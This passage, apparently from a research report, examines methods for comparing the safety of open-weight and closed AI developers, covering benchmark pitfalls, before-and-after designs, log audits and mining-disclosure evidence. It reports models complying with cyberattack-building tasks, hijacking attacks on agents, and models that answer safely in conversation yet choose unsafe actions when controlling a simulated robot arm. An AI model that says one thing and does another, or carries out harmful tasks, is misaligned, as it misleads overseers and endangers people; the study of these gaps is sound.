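Outside testers could start on this design immediately, and CAISI has done part of it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. But none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

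CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but for the safeguard tests it used the American models as ordinary customers get them, with the companies' filters switched on. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) acknowledges the same mismatch in its finding that closed systems were more secure. Comparing a bare model with a protected service is fair if the question is what a typical attacker will meet, but it can't show which developer trained the safer model. A better study would test each model with and without its usual filters, and would also test altered copies of the open models, which CAISI did not do.

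Unless a test compares similar models, its results can look more decisive than they are. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The median closed model broke the rules of medical ethics 23.7 per cent of the time, and the median open model 72.8 per cent. But some open models had as few as 0.6 billion weights, and size and release date explained most of the differences among the open models. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing small, old models with leading ones.

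In other comparisons, openness was a poor guide to safety. On dangerous scientific questions in *SciHazard* (2026), open models had a worse average harm score than closed ones (1.41 versus 0.94), mostly because the closed models refused more often. When models did answer, the two groups' answers were about equally harmful. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an open-weight Llama model was the easiest of 12 models to lead into harmful actions, but another open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, did better than every closed model except Anthropic's.

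The choice of test can also change the answer. *SayDo* (2026) asked six models what an imaginary robot should do, then let them control a simulated robot arm. In conversation, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appeared as safe as OpenAI's model, choosing an unsafe action 2 per cent of the time, but with the arm it did so 80 per cent of the time. Kimi K3 went from 12 to 80 per cent. The closed models' average hardly changed.

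Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three safety tests on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last on recognising harmless behaviour as harmless and second-last on resisting hidden instructions. It may have come first partly because it is less capable, since the scoring gives a model credit for every step it fails to complete, whether it refused or couldn't do it.

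Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample misleads. Two of the measures had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.64) across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A comparison of three or four open developers with as many closed ones could easily find a spurious pattern.

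Studies comparing open and closed models classify them by whether anyone can download the weights, which is a poor measure of transparency. A test of the claim would have to include models such as OLMo and Apertus and compare them with equally weak closed models. Such a test could measure everyday failures, but it would provide little evidence about disasters that only a very capable model could cause.

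### Developers that change their openness

Following one developer through a change avoids some of these problems, because its staff, country and customers stay roughly the same. Mistral and OpenAI, for example, have moved between open and closed releases. A simple before-and-after comparison would still mislead, because models improve anyway. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) followed several families of models over time and found that the newest version of each wrote working, secure code more often than the first. It also found that openness did not determine how a family developed.

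Researchers can allow for this by comparing the developer with others that didn't change. Suppose its models fail 40 per cent of a set of safety tests before it starts publishing its data and code, and 30 per cent a year later. That looks like an improvement of ten points. But if similar developers went from 40 to 25 per cent without changing anything, the developer did worse than expected:

effect of the change = (30 − 40) − (25 − 40) = +5 points

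The comparison works only if the developer would have followed the same path as the others had it not changed its openness. That may not be true, because the reasons a company changes its openness may also affect its safety. For example, a company that is losing customers might publish its weights to win attention and cut its safety staff in the same month.

Changes in reporting also make it difficult to compare a developer's record over time. Mengesha and colleagues note that a bias largely cancels out between two periods if it stays the same in both. But a developer that becomes more transparent will probably disclose more of its incidents, so the bias changes and its record appears to get worse. Researchers should therefore rely on outside tests and exclude the developer's own incident reports.

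### Audits with access to internal records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases rarely contain the activity logs and system details needed to find out why a failure happened. Developers can collect these records for their own products. An auditor with access to the logs could also estimate what share of its serious failures a developer disclosed. For example, if the auditor found ten serious failures in a random sample of 200,000 uses, the rate would be 50 per million. A developer with a billion uses that year would have had about 50,000 serious failures, which the auditor could compare with the number the developer disclosed.

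Auditors could also count near misses, such as harmful actions that a monitor blocked. These are far more common than disasters, so they can reveal a difference between developers much sooner. *Quantifying Automation Risk* notes that aviation has a well-established system for reporting near misses confidentially, while health care and content moderation have less standardised ones.

The companies have to give the auditors access, and they may set the terms, as OpenAI did when it limited the outside review of the July 2026 intrusion to less than three weeks of events. Auditors would also read users' private conversations, so they would need strict rules. A small open-weight developer may have few logs, so auditors would have to request them from the hosting companies, and they still could not examine the use of private copies.

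Regulators could make this design much easier to carry out. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the incident reports that the EU requires. The laws in California and New York don't require public disclosure of incidents either. A regulator could publish how many incidents each developer had and how much its AI was used, without revealing the details of any case.

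### Evidence from other industries

American mines offer some of the best evidence on mandatory disclosure. Christensen and colleagues (2017), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial filings with mines whose owners didn't, and found that the requirement reduced injuries by 13 per cent. The same records were already on a government website, but putting them in front of investors seems to have made managers pay more attention. This fits one part of the claim, that inspection works best when the people who learn of a problem have power over the developer.

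The comparison with mining carries over to AI only in part. A mine owner knows who was hurt, but an AI developer may never hear of the people its model harmed. Investors also care most about harm that costs the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of incidents in which an AI system failed or was attacked. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the figure was 2 per cent.

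Compulsory disclosure can also become a formality. Companies' cybersecurity warnings used to be associated with later break-ins, which made them informative. Allmendinger and colleagues report that this link weakened after the American securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, which led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. AI developers could respond to a disclosure law in the same way, with long safety documents that hardly differ between companies.

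The evidence on size is mostly useful as a warning about underreporting. In American workplace statistics, the smallest workplaces have tended to report fewer injuries per worker than medium-sized ones but to have more deaths per worker. Employers can leave a sprained back out of the records much more easily than a death, so underreporting probably explains part of the difference. This is a reason not to trust a small AI developer's short list of incidents, but it doesn't show how dangerous the developer is, because the statistics measure size by the number of workers on a site and mostly count harm to the firm's own employees.

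Researchers could repeat the mining study for AI using New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and covers large frontier developers but not smaller ones. They could run the same safety tests on both groups before and after that date. The result would be much less certain than the mining study's, because the United States has thousands of mines but only a few frontier developers. The tests would also have to begin within weeks to record how the developers behaved before the law took effect.
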